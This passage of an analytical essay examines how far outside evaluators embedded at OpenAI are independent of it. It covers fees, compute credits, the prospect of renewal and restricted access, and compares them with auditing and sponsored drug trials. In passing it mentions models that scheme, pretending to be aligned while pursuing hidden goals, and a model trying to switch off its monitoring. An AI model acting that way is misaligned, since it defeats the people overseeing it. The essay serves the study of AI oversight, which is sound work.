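By the usual measures, sponsored studies were no sloppier than others. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well studies randomized their patients, for example, and the sponsored ones did better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The favorable tilt must therefore come at least partly from things these measures miss. A manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcome on which the drug does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Authors can also describe mixed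 results too favorably, which would explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

A more innocent possible explanation is that companies pay for trials mostly when they already expect a drug to work. Funding wasn't randomly assigned in these studies, so the review can't show how much of the difference the money caused.

Besides paying for a trial, drug makers often design it, hold the data and help write the paper, so many sponsored studies are closer to OpenAI testing its own models than to Apollo testing them. For Apollo, the 1.34 figure would probably overstate the effect of a fee alone. The figure becomes more relevant the more control a company has over the assessment. In the first stage, Apollo will see only selected models and records. Its analysis of them could be faultless and still give too favorable a picture if the worrying cases were not among them.

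Readers can check for such a mismatch between results and conclusions by comparing the numbers in Apollo's reports with the wording of its summaries. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said that each report will cover its methods, its limitations and any questions it was unable to assess. That will make the comparison easier if OpenAI doesn't redact the supporting numbers.

Together, the three studies make it hard to believe that payment never matters. They cover crude falsification, small shifts in expert opinion and favorable choices in research design. They don't show that a fee alone will corrupt an evaluator, and the one with the cleanest design changed much more than the fee. A reader could reasonably treat OpenAI's payments to Apollo as a reason to check Apollo's reports more carefully, but not to dismiss them.

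### Goodfire and the line between evaluation and contract work

The argument so far depends on the company paying for an evaluation, which is less certain in Goodfire's case. OpenAI gives the main objective of Goodfire's assessment as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". A company that pays for debugging usually wants its product to work better, and informing outsiders is secondary.

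Goodfire's main business is providing this kind of help. In the announcement of its Series B funding round, Goodfire describes its platform as a "model design environment" that developers can use to understand their models and then build them more deliberately. Eric Ho, its chief executive, hopes interpretability will let people "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it".

An earlier project shows what the work can involve. Goodfire studied the later stages of model training at Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their data and code. According to Ai2, Goodfire first predicted how a model's behavior would change before anyone had carried out a full training run. It then investigated a case where training had made the model less safe and traced the problem to individual preference examples, which are pairs of answers used to teach a model which one people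 prefer. Finally, it tested targeted changes to reduce the problem without losing improvements elsewhere.

The first two steps are close to evaluation because they produce findings about a model and its training, while the last is engineering. Combining the two kinds of work at Ai2 did little harm to outsiders, who could in principle check Goodfire's work using the same open materials. OpenAI's training data and checkpoints are private, so if Goodfire corrects a problem there and then reports that the model is safe, hardly anyone outside the company will be able to tell whether the correction worked.

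Some critics think the whole program has drifted toward contract work. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, wrote on X that embedded auditing needs employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". NPR reports that OpenAI had fired him and two other safety staff. Korbak is right that a narrow assignment can keep evaluators away from the worst problems, but a specific job can still be an evaluation. An accountant who audits one year's accounts also has a specific job, and the result is useful to investors because it is a judgment on the company written for outsiders.

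By this standard, Apollo is doing an evaluation, because it tests claims that could be false and reports the results publicly. Goodfire's role is much closer to a consultant's. OpenAI has not announced any claim about its models that Goodfire is supposed to confirm or refute. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but consultants and academic collaborators do that too.

American law deals with a similar problem in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and critics argued that Andersen had been reluctant to challenge a client worth so much to it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the auditor of a public company from selling that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuing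 its assets, running its internal audit and designing its financial information systems. An auditor may still provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them beforehand.

The ban addresses two dangers. The first is that a firm earning large consulting fees from a client has more to lose by upsetting it, even if the audit fee is small. The second is self-review, which Goodfire's assignment also involves. Debugging a training run is like designing an accounting system because both shape what an independent assessor would later have to examine. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Goodfire could repair OpenAI's training runs or assess them for the public, but not both.

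No such rule applies to OpenAI, and copying the accounting rule exactly could be wasteful. A researcher who finds the training examples behind a dangerous behavior often has a good idea of how to fix it, and it would make little sense to forbid her from telling the company. Accountants have a workable compromise. An auditor may, and sometimes must, tell a client about weaknesses in its financial controls, but may not design the new controls. Similarly, Goodfire could identify the examples that caused a problem and leave the repair to OpenAI's staff.

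The other organizations in OpenAI's program could also keep repair separate from evaluation. If Goodfire has helped debug the reinforcement learning run that METR is due to examine, METR is better placed to judge whether the result is safe, because it would not be assessing its own repairs. OpenAI has not said publicly which runs Goodfire will work on.

Goodfire's contribution may still prove the most useful of the four for making OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI evidently values its skills, having reportedly tried to buy the company. A consultant can do excellent safety work without being independent. But calling this work an embedded assessment may lead readers to count Goodfire as a fourth outside check on OpenAI, when the public has at most three.

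## Compute credits and covered costs

Whether the credits that METR and Transluce may accept from OpenAI amount to payment depends on what they can use them for. Credits for general research are worth much more to an evaluator than credits it can use only to test OpenAI's models, and desk space is worth less than either.

### What counts as a payment

An evaluator can spend compute credits on any of its work, including research unrelated to the company that gave them. Suppose an evaluator has budgeted $200,000 to run OpenAI's models over the next year, and OpenAI then gives it $200,000 in credits. The evaluator can now spend the budgeted money on salaries. A check for the same amount would have left it in the same position, so the credits are a payment.

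MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, already accounts for credits this way. Its *Financial Transparency* lists access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under "Compute Credits" in its non-cash donations for 2026. MATS estimates the value at $120,000. Credits are also valuable enough that attackers have stolen access to them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets software run a company's models and charges the usage to an account. They used up "a substantial amount of credits" on publicly available models. METR did not say which company's models they ran or whether the credits had been free.

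Compute that an evaluator can use only for the assessment is different. If Transluce runs 10,000 test conversations on one of OpenAI's internal models, OpenAI bears the cost and Transluce gets data for its report. When the pilot ends, Transluce has nothing left to spend. Similarly, a factory bears a cost when it runs its machines for a safety inspector, but few people would call that paying the inspector.

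The distinction is less clear when an evaluator would have run the same tests at its own expense, since the free compute then saves it money. An evaluator may also learn things that help its other work. Transluce, which offers a product called Docent for analyzing the behavior of AI agents, can use some of its own tools during the pilot. Trying them on transcripts that few outsiders have seen might help Transluce improve them. But it would get that benefit from access to the transcripts even if it paid OpenAI for the compute.

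Devices and workspace are the least like a payment. OpenAI probably supplies them mainly for security, since it can control what leaves its own laptops and offices. The evaluator returns the laptops and presumably still pays rent on its own office. Daily contact with OpenAI's staff may make an evaluator more sympathetic to them, but that effect wouldn't come from the value of the workspace.

| What the company supplies | Where the evaluator can use it | What the evaluator keeps | Is it a payment? |
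|---|---|---|---|
| Compute credits | Any of its work | Unspent credits, and any money they saved | Yes |
| Compute for the assessment | The assessment only | Data and experience | Usually not |
| Devices and workspace | On site | Nothing | No |

OpenAI also covers costs for Apollo, an evaluator it pays. In the part of its post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises Apollo the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". The fact that OpenAI supplies an evaluator's compute therefore doesn't show whether it also pays the evaluator.

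### Transluce's terms and the press report

Transluce described its compensation terms on 13 November 2026, three days before OpenAI's announcement. Neither Transluce nor its staff are accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will cover the cost of compute, provide devices and infrastructure on site, and lend the team temporary workspace. Because the terms include staff, they also rule out OpenAI paying individual evaluators while their employer takes nothing.

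TechCrunch's report that Transluce may accept credits can still be true. Most likely, TechCrunch used "credits" loosely to mean the compute OpenAI is covering. Transluce's general policy allows credits, so the report may instead have described an option that Transluce hasn't used. Transluce could also accept credits later, because its statement about payment applies only to the pilot, not to the fuller assessment in 2027.

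If Transluce uses "payment" to mean only money, as its policy uses "funding", it could accept credits for its general research and still truthfully say that it took no payment. Nothing public suggests that it has done this, and it would be odd to list the devices and workspace but leave out a more valuable gift. Transluce could remove the doubt by stating in its final report whether OpenAI gave it any credits that it could spend on other work.

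### METR's policy on money and free tokens

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies measure and price the use of their models. METR lists research and engineering separately from evaluations, so it evidently uses the tokens for more than assessing the companies that supply them. The tokens are therefore closer to compute credits than to covered costs, and by the reasoning above they are a payment in kind.

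The same policy covers METR's work at Anthropic. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments and says they have also provided access and tokens. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also supplied the team of six with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR gives no figure for the tokens from any company, so outsiders can't tell how much they are worth or whether OpenAI offered more of them as part of the embedded program.

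Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Free tokens make operational dependence hard to judge. If METR's engineers wrote most of their software with Claude, Anthropic's model, losing free use of it would slow down all of METR's work, including its assessments of other companies. But METR could pay for Claude or switch to a competitor's model, and it has tokens from several companies, so it probably depends only mildly on any one of them. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how many tokens each company provides.

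METR is stricter than Transluce about accepting cash. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and METR's *Why donate?* says that having a wide range of independent donors is how it keeps its evaluations trustworthy. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, so it would have had to refuse the gifts Transluce received from such employees in 2025.

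The two rules are a little odd together. METR would turn down $1,000 from an OpenAI engineer, yet it accepts tokens from OpenAI that may well be worth far more. One justification is that METR can get cash from someone else but needs to run a company's models to test them. This is a good reason to accept tokens for evaluations, but a weaker one to accept them for everyday engineering, which METR could pay for out of its donations.

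Apollo Research takes almost the opposite approach and prefers charging a market fee to receiving separate grants. It is unclear whether Apollo would count free tokens as a grant. A fee has the advantage that both sides must agree on an amount, which Apollo could in principle publish. An evaluator that receives free tokens from five companies may not have added up their total value.

### An illustration of what the compute could be worth

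Neither OpenAI nor the evaluators have said how much compute the assessments will use, so the following calculation is only an illustration. A team of six, the size of Apollo's, working for the four months of Apollo's assignment (about 85 working days) would put in about 510 person-days.

It bases daily use on figures for OpenAI's own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of model output a day through coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

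| Assumed use | Team's use per day | Total over 85 days |
|---|---|---|
| All six at the median | $3,600 | $306,000 |
| Five at the median, one at the 90th percentile | $10,000 | $850,000 |
| All six at the 90th percentile | $42,000 | $3.57 million |

These totals could be too low. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects, so those who do hands-on research may use more than the median. Its figures also omit some usage, and usage was rising quickly. They cover only the agents that help staff with their work, while an evaluator must also run the model it is testing, perhaps many thousands of times. But security rules might keep evaluators from using agents as freely as OpenAI's staff do, which would lower the totals.

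The table uses list prices, which may be well above what the compute costs OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on inference (running finished models), which implied a margin of roughly 50% on revenue of about $3.7 billion. At the same margin, $306,000 of model use would cost OpenAI $153,000. The margin may have changed a lot since then. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reports that the company has found a large saving. If that halved the $153,000 while prices stayed the same, the model use would cost OpenAI $76,500.

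But these estimates leave out the research OpenAI gives up when it lends chips to an evaluator. Its supply of chips is limited, and its own researchers have plenty of uses for them. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In a set of its reinforcement learning work, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI took this as a sign that researchers had found other uses for the capacity. When chips are in such demand, the research OpenAI forgoes by lending them can be worth more than the expense of running them.

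The credits' value to the evaluator depends on what it would have bought anyway. Suppose it had planned to spend $100,000 on OpenAI's models and receives $306,000 in credits. The first $100,000 is worth the same as cash. The other $206,000 covers model use that the evaluator had not thought worth buying at list price, so it probably values that part at less than $206,000. If OpenAI restricted the credits to the assessment, they would free up none of the evaluator's money unless it had planned to pay for those tests itself.

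These differences affect influence as well as bookkeeping. If an evaluator would have bought all of the model use anyway, OpenAI could give it a benefit worth $306,000 for perhaps half that cost. A company that wanted an evaluator's goodwill would then get more of it per dollar from credits than from cash. A huge allowance that the evaluator barely uses gives the company little influence over the evaluator, despite its high list price.

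### Whether credits compromise an evaluator less than cash

The best argument for credits is that they give the individuals who write a report less to gain from pleasing the company, because an evaluator can't pay bonuses in credits or distribute them to shareholders. Credits also go mostly toward research, which is the purpose of a nonprofit like METR.

This argument is stronger for individual researchers than for the organizations that employ them. An organization that saves money on compute can hire another researcher, and it could lose that researcher if the credits end. Transluce said in a fundraising appeal that earned revenue makes up only about 20% of its funding, and it asked donors to support it while that share grows. General credits from OpenAI would reduce how much such an organization has to raise.

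Credits can also tie an evaluator's research to one company, because OpenAI's credits, unlike cash, pay only for what OpenAI offers. An evaluator with a large supply of them has a reason to build its software around OpenAI's models, and after a year or two it might have to rewrite and recheck much of that software to switch. Its findings could become more or less favorable to OpenAI, because free use of the models also makes it cheaper to find faults in them. METR is less exposed because it gets tokens from several companies. Access to different companies' models also suits its best-known research, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete and found that the length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

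A company may be able to cancel unspent credits easily, but it is hard for it to take back cash it has already paid an evaluator. Credits can also be less secure than a fee OpenAI has yet to pay. Apollo could presumably sue for a fee that its contract guarantees, but an evaluator has a much weaker claim to a gift. Gyges (2026) argues more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke at its discretion. Losing free tokens would do METR less harm than losing its role evaluating Anthropic, because it can buy tokens for public models but cannot buy access to Anthropic's internal systems elsewhere.

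The research on who pays auditors, rating agencies and medical researchers was about money, so it doesn't directly test whether credits bias an evaluator less. Judging from the arguments alone, the difference is probably small when the evaluator can spend the credits freely. Credits tempt individuals less than cash does, but the company can withdraw them more easily. It is hard to defend a rule that forbids $300,000 in cash but allows unlimited general-purpose tokens without requiring the evaluator to state their value.

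A strong argument for free compute is that nobody can test a closed model without its owner's compute. OpenAI does not release the weights of its main models, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. The models therefore run only on hardware controlled by OpenAI or a licensed partner, such as Microsoft. An evaluator could pay to use a model that OpenAI sells to the public, but OpenAI doesn't sell access to checkpoints from the middle of a training run.

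Insisting that evaluators pay for model use could also be counterproductive. An evaluator that bought $306,000 of model use at list price would be giving its donors' money to the company it was assessing, and at a 50% margin OpenAI would keep $153,000 after the cost of running the models. Many donors would rather have OpenAI cover the model use. The evaluator might also run fewer tests to save money, which would make its report worse without making it more independent.

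The reply justifies OpenAI covering the compute for an assessment, even a generous amount. It doesn't justify free tokens for an evaluator's other research, which the evaluator could do with models it pays for. The two are easy to separate in practice. OpenAI could put all of an evaluator's assessment work on an account that closes when the work ends, and the evaluator could publish the value of any other credits it accepts. METR could start by stating the list price of the tokens it receives from each company in a year, much as MATS stated the value of its gift from OpenAI.

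## Long-term partnerships and the prospect of further work

OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as the start of longer relationships. All four evaluators therefore have reason to think about future work with the company while they write up their current assessments, whether or not OpenAI pays them.

### How OpenAI and the evaluators describe what comes next

In its November announcement, OpenAI called the assessments a "first phase" and the four organizations its "pilot" assessors. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships and that it would share what it learned to help establish best practices for the industry. OpenAI had used similar language a year earlier, writing in its 2025 policy on outside testing that "sustained relationships built on trusted access" help people keep up with new risks. It also wanted qualified organizations that could evaluate its models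 regularly.

None of these statements commits OpenAI to keeping any particular evaluator. It is also unclear who will decide which evaluators stay, and whether their findings will affect that decision. This uncertainty gives an evaluator more reason to please OpenAI than a firm answer would, because softening a report could not affect a second assignment that OpenAI had already guaranteed or ruled out.

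Transluce has the clearest prospect of more work. Its six-week pilot should end around mid-January 2027, and it intends to begin the fuller assessment early that year. It also expects the pilot to help it build a larger program of placing its evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI has the right to see the pilot report before publication, so it may read Transluce's findings before it settles the terms of the next assessment. This may not influence what Transluce writes, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by signing the second agreement before it receives the first report.

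Apollo Research has the longest publicly known record of repeat work with OpenAI. It began operating in mid-2023, and by May 2024 it had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers train models further, before OpenAI launched it. Later that year it tested o1 before release and published a paper alongside OpenAI's safety document. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) notes that TIME, The Times and other outlets covered the findings.

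The two organizations then moved from testing to joint research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes evaluations they developed together and an early method for reducing scheming. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. A later project examined how models behave when they know they are being evaluated or overseen. Apollo had worked on at least seven projects with or for OpenAI before the pilot, including the assessments of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol and the research on graders' preferences.

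### DeAngelo's argument about future income

Accountants have long debated how the prospect of more work affects an auditor. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo examined the common practice of charging new clients less than the first audit cost to perform, in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation*. American regulators worried that an audit firm that did this would feel beholden to the client until it had recovered the loss.

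DeAngelo argued that the regulators were worried about the wrong thing. An auditor spends a lot of time in its first year learning a client's business and accounts. If the client changes auditors, the new one has to repeat this work, and the client bears costs of its own. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its yearly costs without losing the client to a competitor. Firms bid low for the first audit because they are competing for these later profits.

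By the second year, the auditor's first-year loss is a sunk cost, so it gives the auditor no reason to favor the client. The later profits do, because the client can end them by hiring another auditor. In a companion paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo described an opposing incentive. An auditor caught hiding one client's errors may lose profits from its other clients too, so a firm with many clients has more to lose by favoring any one of them.

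A simple inequality, which is not in DeAngelo's own notation, captures both forces. Suppose an evaluator has found a problem and can either report it plainly or soften it. Self-interest favors softening when

pV > qR

- p is the fall in the chance of renewal if the evaluator publishes the finding plainly.
- V is the value of renewal, meaning everything the evaluator expects to gain in fees, credits, access or standing if the company keeps working with it.
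- q is the chance that someone exposes a softened finding.
- R is the loss of reputation that would follow, expressed in money.

The table works through three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | p | V | q | R | pV | qR | Self-interest favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | $5 million | 0.1 | $8 million | $1 million | $0.8 million | Softening |
| Exposure more likely | 0.2 | $5 million | 0.2 | $8 million | $1 million | $1.6 million | Reporting plainly |
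| Renewal worth less | 0.2 | $2 million | 0.1 | $8 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | Reporting plainly |

In the starting case, honest reporting becomes the better choice for the evaluator once the chance of exposure passes 12.5%. A modest increase in outside checking could therefore help as much as a large cut in what the evaluator stands to gain.

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps many people from softening a finding even when they would profit from it. It also leaves out any boost to an evaluator's reputation from publishing bad news. If that boost were worth $300,000, softening the finding would cost the evaluator $1.1 million in the starting case and gain it only $1 million. But the hope of returning can bias a researcher's judgment even if nobody does this calculation.

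For embedded evaluators, q is probably low, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence. The board committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings could notice if OpenAI had removed something important, but not if Transluce had softened a finding before sending it.

### The value of renewal to an unpaid evaluator

METR and Transluce take no cash from OpenAI, but renewing their partnerships can still be very valuable to them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it several things, most of which it could not have bought anywhere: two versions of the model, the model's raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

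METR also needs companies to keep cooperating. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. If a major company dropped out, the next report would be less informative about the industry as a whole, and METR could no longer track how that company's risks were changing.

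Access can also bring in money indirectly. Suppose a nonprofit raises $10 million a year, a fifth of it from donors who give mainly because the nonprofit has access to OpenAI. If OpenAI ended the relationship and the nonprofit took two and a half years to replace those donors, it would lose $5 million, the same as V in the starting case, even though OpenAI had paid it nothing.

If OpenAI also paid this nonprofit for each assessment, and the nonprofit expected a $100,000 profit on the next contract, V would rise from $5 million to $5.1 million. Turning down the fee would reduce what it stands to lose by only about 2%. A fee could matter much more to an evaluator with larger profits or less valuable access.

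An evaluator may also want to keep its access for unselfish reasons. If its researchers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that few outsiders can check for one, they may think that losing access would endanger everyone. They could then persuade themselves to soften a minor finding so that they would still be there to catch a major one. Rules about money can't easily prevent this reasoning, and an evaluator that cares deeply about safety may be especially prone to it. Softening the finding could also undermine safety, since a problem that looks minor may turn out to be the first sign of something worse.

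OpenAI's conduct so far gives some reason to think p is not very large. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, including that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing. Less than a month later, OpenAI said it had preliminarily agreed to have METR assess its monitoring again, so one published criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But OpenAI could fix those gaps, and a finding that forced it to delay a valuable model would be a harder test.

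Apollo has criticized OpenAI midway through its assignment. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo reportedly considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. An evaluator that cared only about renewal would be unlikely to complain in public. But a complaint about access can also help Apollo negotiate better terms next time, which a damaging finding about a model would not obviously do. The complaint therefore suggests that Apollo is independent, but less strongly than an unfavorable finding would.

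### The case for long relationships

A company and its evaluators may have good reasons to keep working together. Large AI companies have complicated training systems, and a returning evaluator doesn't have to spend its first weeks learning what the records mean. In the June evaluation, OpenAI could update its earlier answers to METR's questionnaire, which let METR concentrate on what had changed. An evaluator that has seen several training runs can also recognize an unusual one.

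Trust may also lead a company to share more. The pilot will give Transluce and OpenAI a chance to see how the arrangement works, and they plan broader and deeper access for the 2027 assessment. Apollo Research made a technical argument for continuity in October 2026, writing that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify a company's claims about scheming. A model could behave well during a four-month visit and badly after the next round of training.

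An evaluator can gain these benefits of a long stay without DeAngelo's problem, which comes from the company's power to end the relationship. Under a four-year contract that OpenAI could neither cancel nor extend, an evaluator would have time to learn the systems and no renewal to protect. On a series of short assignments, by contrast, it must repeatedly win renewal while it is still learning.

### Evidence on auditor tenure and rotation

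Researchers have studied for decades whether auditors do worse work when they keep the same client for years, and their results conflict even when they use the same kind of evidence. One useful test is whether an auditor issues a going-concern warning, a statement that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors.

In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that had gone bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have given no warning beforehand if they were in their early years with the client. This fits the view that new auditors don't yet know enough about the client, though they could also be more anxious to keep a client they have just won.

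Carey and Simnett (2006) found nearly the reverse in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, a study of Australian companies. Auditors were less likely to issue a warning about a financially distressed client when the same partner, the senior accountant in charge of the audit, had served it for more than seven years. Both findings can be true because one concerns firms and the other individuals. A firm may learn more about a client over time, while a partner who stays too long may grow too sympathetic to its managers.

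*Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) draws on a large audit firm's internal reviews of its own work. Reviewers gave first-year audits lower marks, and quality improved soon afterwards. It fell again in very long relationships, but only among private clients. For companies registered with the American securities regulator, a high-quality audit was most likely after a very long relationship. Investors and regulators pay more attention to those companies' accounts, which may have given auditors more reason to stay careful, so q in the inequality was probably higher.

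Clients and auditors usually choose how long to stay together, which is a problem for all these comparisons. A stable company with simple accounts may keep its auditor for 20 years, while a company hiding losses may look for a new one. Countries that force auditors to leave after a fixed period give researchers a better test.

Italy long limited audit firms to three consecutive three-year terms with a listed company. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors became more conservative in the third term, when they could no longer hope for renewal, as DeAngelo's argument predicts. But auditors also knew the client best in the third term. Another Italian study, by Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later. Either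 greater knowledge or the end of any hope of renewal could explain both results.

China's rules help separate the explanations because they require the individual partner to change after five years but let the firm stay. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made clients correct their draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner knew that a colleague would soon look over the same accounts, and the new one came to them fresh. The new partner's unfamiliarity with the client evidently did not cancel out the benefit, perhaps because the rest of the firm still knew the client.

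Lawmakers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires the firm to leave after ten years, although member states can allow extensions.

Factory inspection resembles AI evaluation more closely than accounting does, because inspectors look for harmful conduct rather than errors in accounts. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions. Inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories may have corrected their problems after the first visit, but the result is also consistent with inspectors becoming more lenient toward people they knew.

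The evidence for changing people is stronger than the evidence for changing organizations. METR could keep its knowledge of OpenAI's systems while replacing the staff who lead each assessment, and a new leader could reexamine some of the ambiguous transcripts from the previous assessment. Replacing METR entirely would lose more knowledge, and OpenAI would have few experienced organizations to choose from. None of the current assignments is long enough to produce the problems seen after seven years of auditing. The more immediate problem is that the assessors have little experience and their renewal is undecided, so readers should check these first reports most carefully.

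### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

For Goodfire, future business with OpenAI could mean the sale of the whole company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the two companies discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership" in the months before the program. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The reported price was more than $5 billion. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, at most a quarter of that price, when it raised $150 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

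The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire won't do whatever OpenAI wants for money. Mowshowitz repeats the reported reason, that Goodfire's leaders think they can be more valuable in another way, and invites readers to judge their motives accordingly. But owners can also turn down $5 billion for commercial reasons. They may expect a higher price later, or think they can earn more by selling to several AI companies, which would be harder if OpenAI owned the business. Goodfire's leaders may have had several motives. The reports don't establish whether OpenAI made a formal offer or only discussed a price, so readers can't tell from them which motive mattered most.

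OpenAI could still have influence after the refusal. A second bid at the same price would presumably not tempt the owners much, but a higher one might. If they value the company at $6 billion and see a 5% chance that OpenAI will one day offer $8 billion, that possibility is worth $100 million to them, or 20 times the V in the starting case. As in this invented example, the prospect of a sale could matter far more than an assessment fee, even if a sale is unlikely.

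It is less obvious which findings would make a sale more likely. OpenAI would be buying Goodfire for its skill at explaining what happens inside models, and Goodfire can best demonstrate that skill by finding faults that OpenAI's own staff have missed. Goodfire thus has good reason to be frank with OpenAI's researchers, but less reason to be frank in what it publishes, where the same fault could embarrass a possible buyer.

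OpenAI could also hire individual Goodfire researchers without buying the company, though nothing public suggests it has tried this during the assessment. Goodfire could make its public findings easier to judge by stating in each report whether it is discussing a sale to OpenAI and whether any of the researchers involved are discussing jobs there.

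## Dependence on the company for access

Only OpenAI can give outsiders access to the records of its largest reinforcement learning run, so even an evaluator that takes no cash or credits depends on the company. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it could not have bought that access. OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment in advance and can refuse requests to look further. It also approves the people Transluce sends. When an assessment ends, OpenAI can decline to arrange another.

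Depending on OpenAI for access can damage an assessment in two ways. OpenAI may show an evaluator too little to support a conclusion, or the evaluator may soften a conclusion because it fears losing access. Suppose a team is checking whether a model tried to switch off its monitoring. If the team sees records from only one stage of training, it can't tell whether the model tried at another stage, however honest its researchers are. If it sees everything and finds three attempts, it may still call them "ambiguous" in the hope of being allowed back.

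### The published terms of access

OpenAI limited the evaluators' access to its systems. In the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, checkpoints and technical documentation, "based on what each evaluation needs". The table lists the main restrictions that OpenAI, the evaluators or their critics have described.

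| Restriction | Whom it affects | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access covers agreed systems and records | All four evaluators | Problems elsewhere fall outside the assessment |
| OpenAI approves a list of employees for discussions | Apollo | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| No access to internal Slack, the company's messaging tool | All four, according to Sydney Von Arx | Evaluators can't see what employees tell one another |
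| OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce | A new lead may go nowhere |
| OpenAI approves the embedded staff | Transluce | OpenAI can keep out a particular researcher |

Within its one training run, METR has more freedom than the table shows. It can revise its searches and experiments as it goes, so an odd result in the first week can determine what it looks for in the second. Transluce can also follow up an odd result, but it has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing reasonable requests and will let readers judge the refusals.

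Transluce's promise does not cover cases where OpenAI rejects its staff. OpenAI may screen the people Transluce proposes for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could also use vague worries about confidentiality to reject an investigator with a record of finding embarrassing problems. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has done so. Transluce could settle the question by stating in its report whether OpenAI rejected anyone.

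The rule about conversations affects employees as well as evaluators. According to NPR, it applies to Apollo even when an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo first. Such an employee who wanted to warn Apollo privately about a training run therefore couldn't discuss anything of substance until OpenAI knew about the contact. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, but this helps only if the evaluator knows whom to ask for.

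Slack matters for a similar reason. Messages can show what worried staff at the time, which the company may have left out of its official records. If an engineer told a colleague that a monitor had been off all weekend, that message might be the only sign that an evaluator should look for missing records. OpenAI has good reason not to open all of Slack, because employees also use it for matters unrelated to safety, but it could give METR access to the channels where staff discuss the training run that METR is assessing.

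### What part of the record can show

An evaluator that sees only some kinds of records cannot make up for this by reading more of them. If it checks *n* records chosen at random and finds no case of a behavior, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate among the records it sampled from is below 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no case is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small and falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

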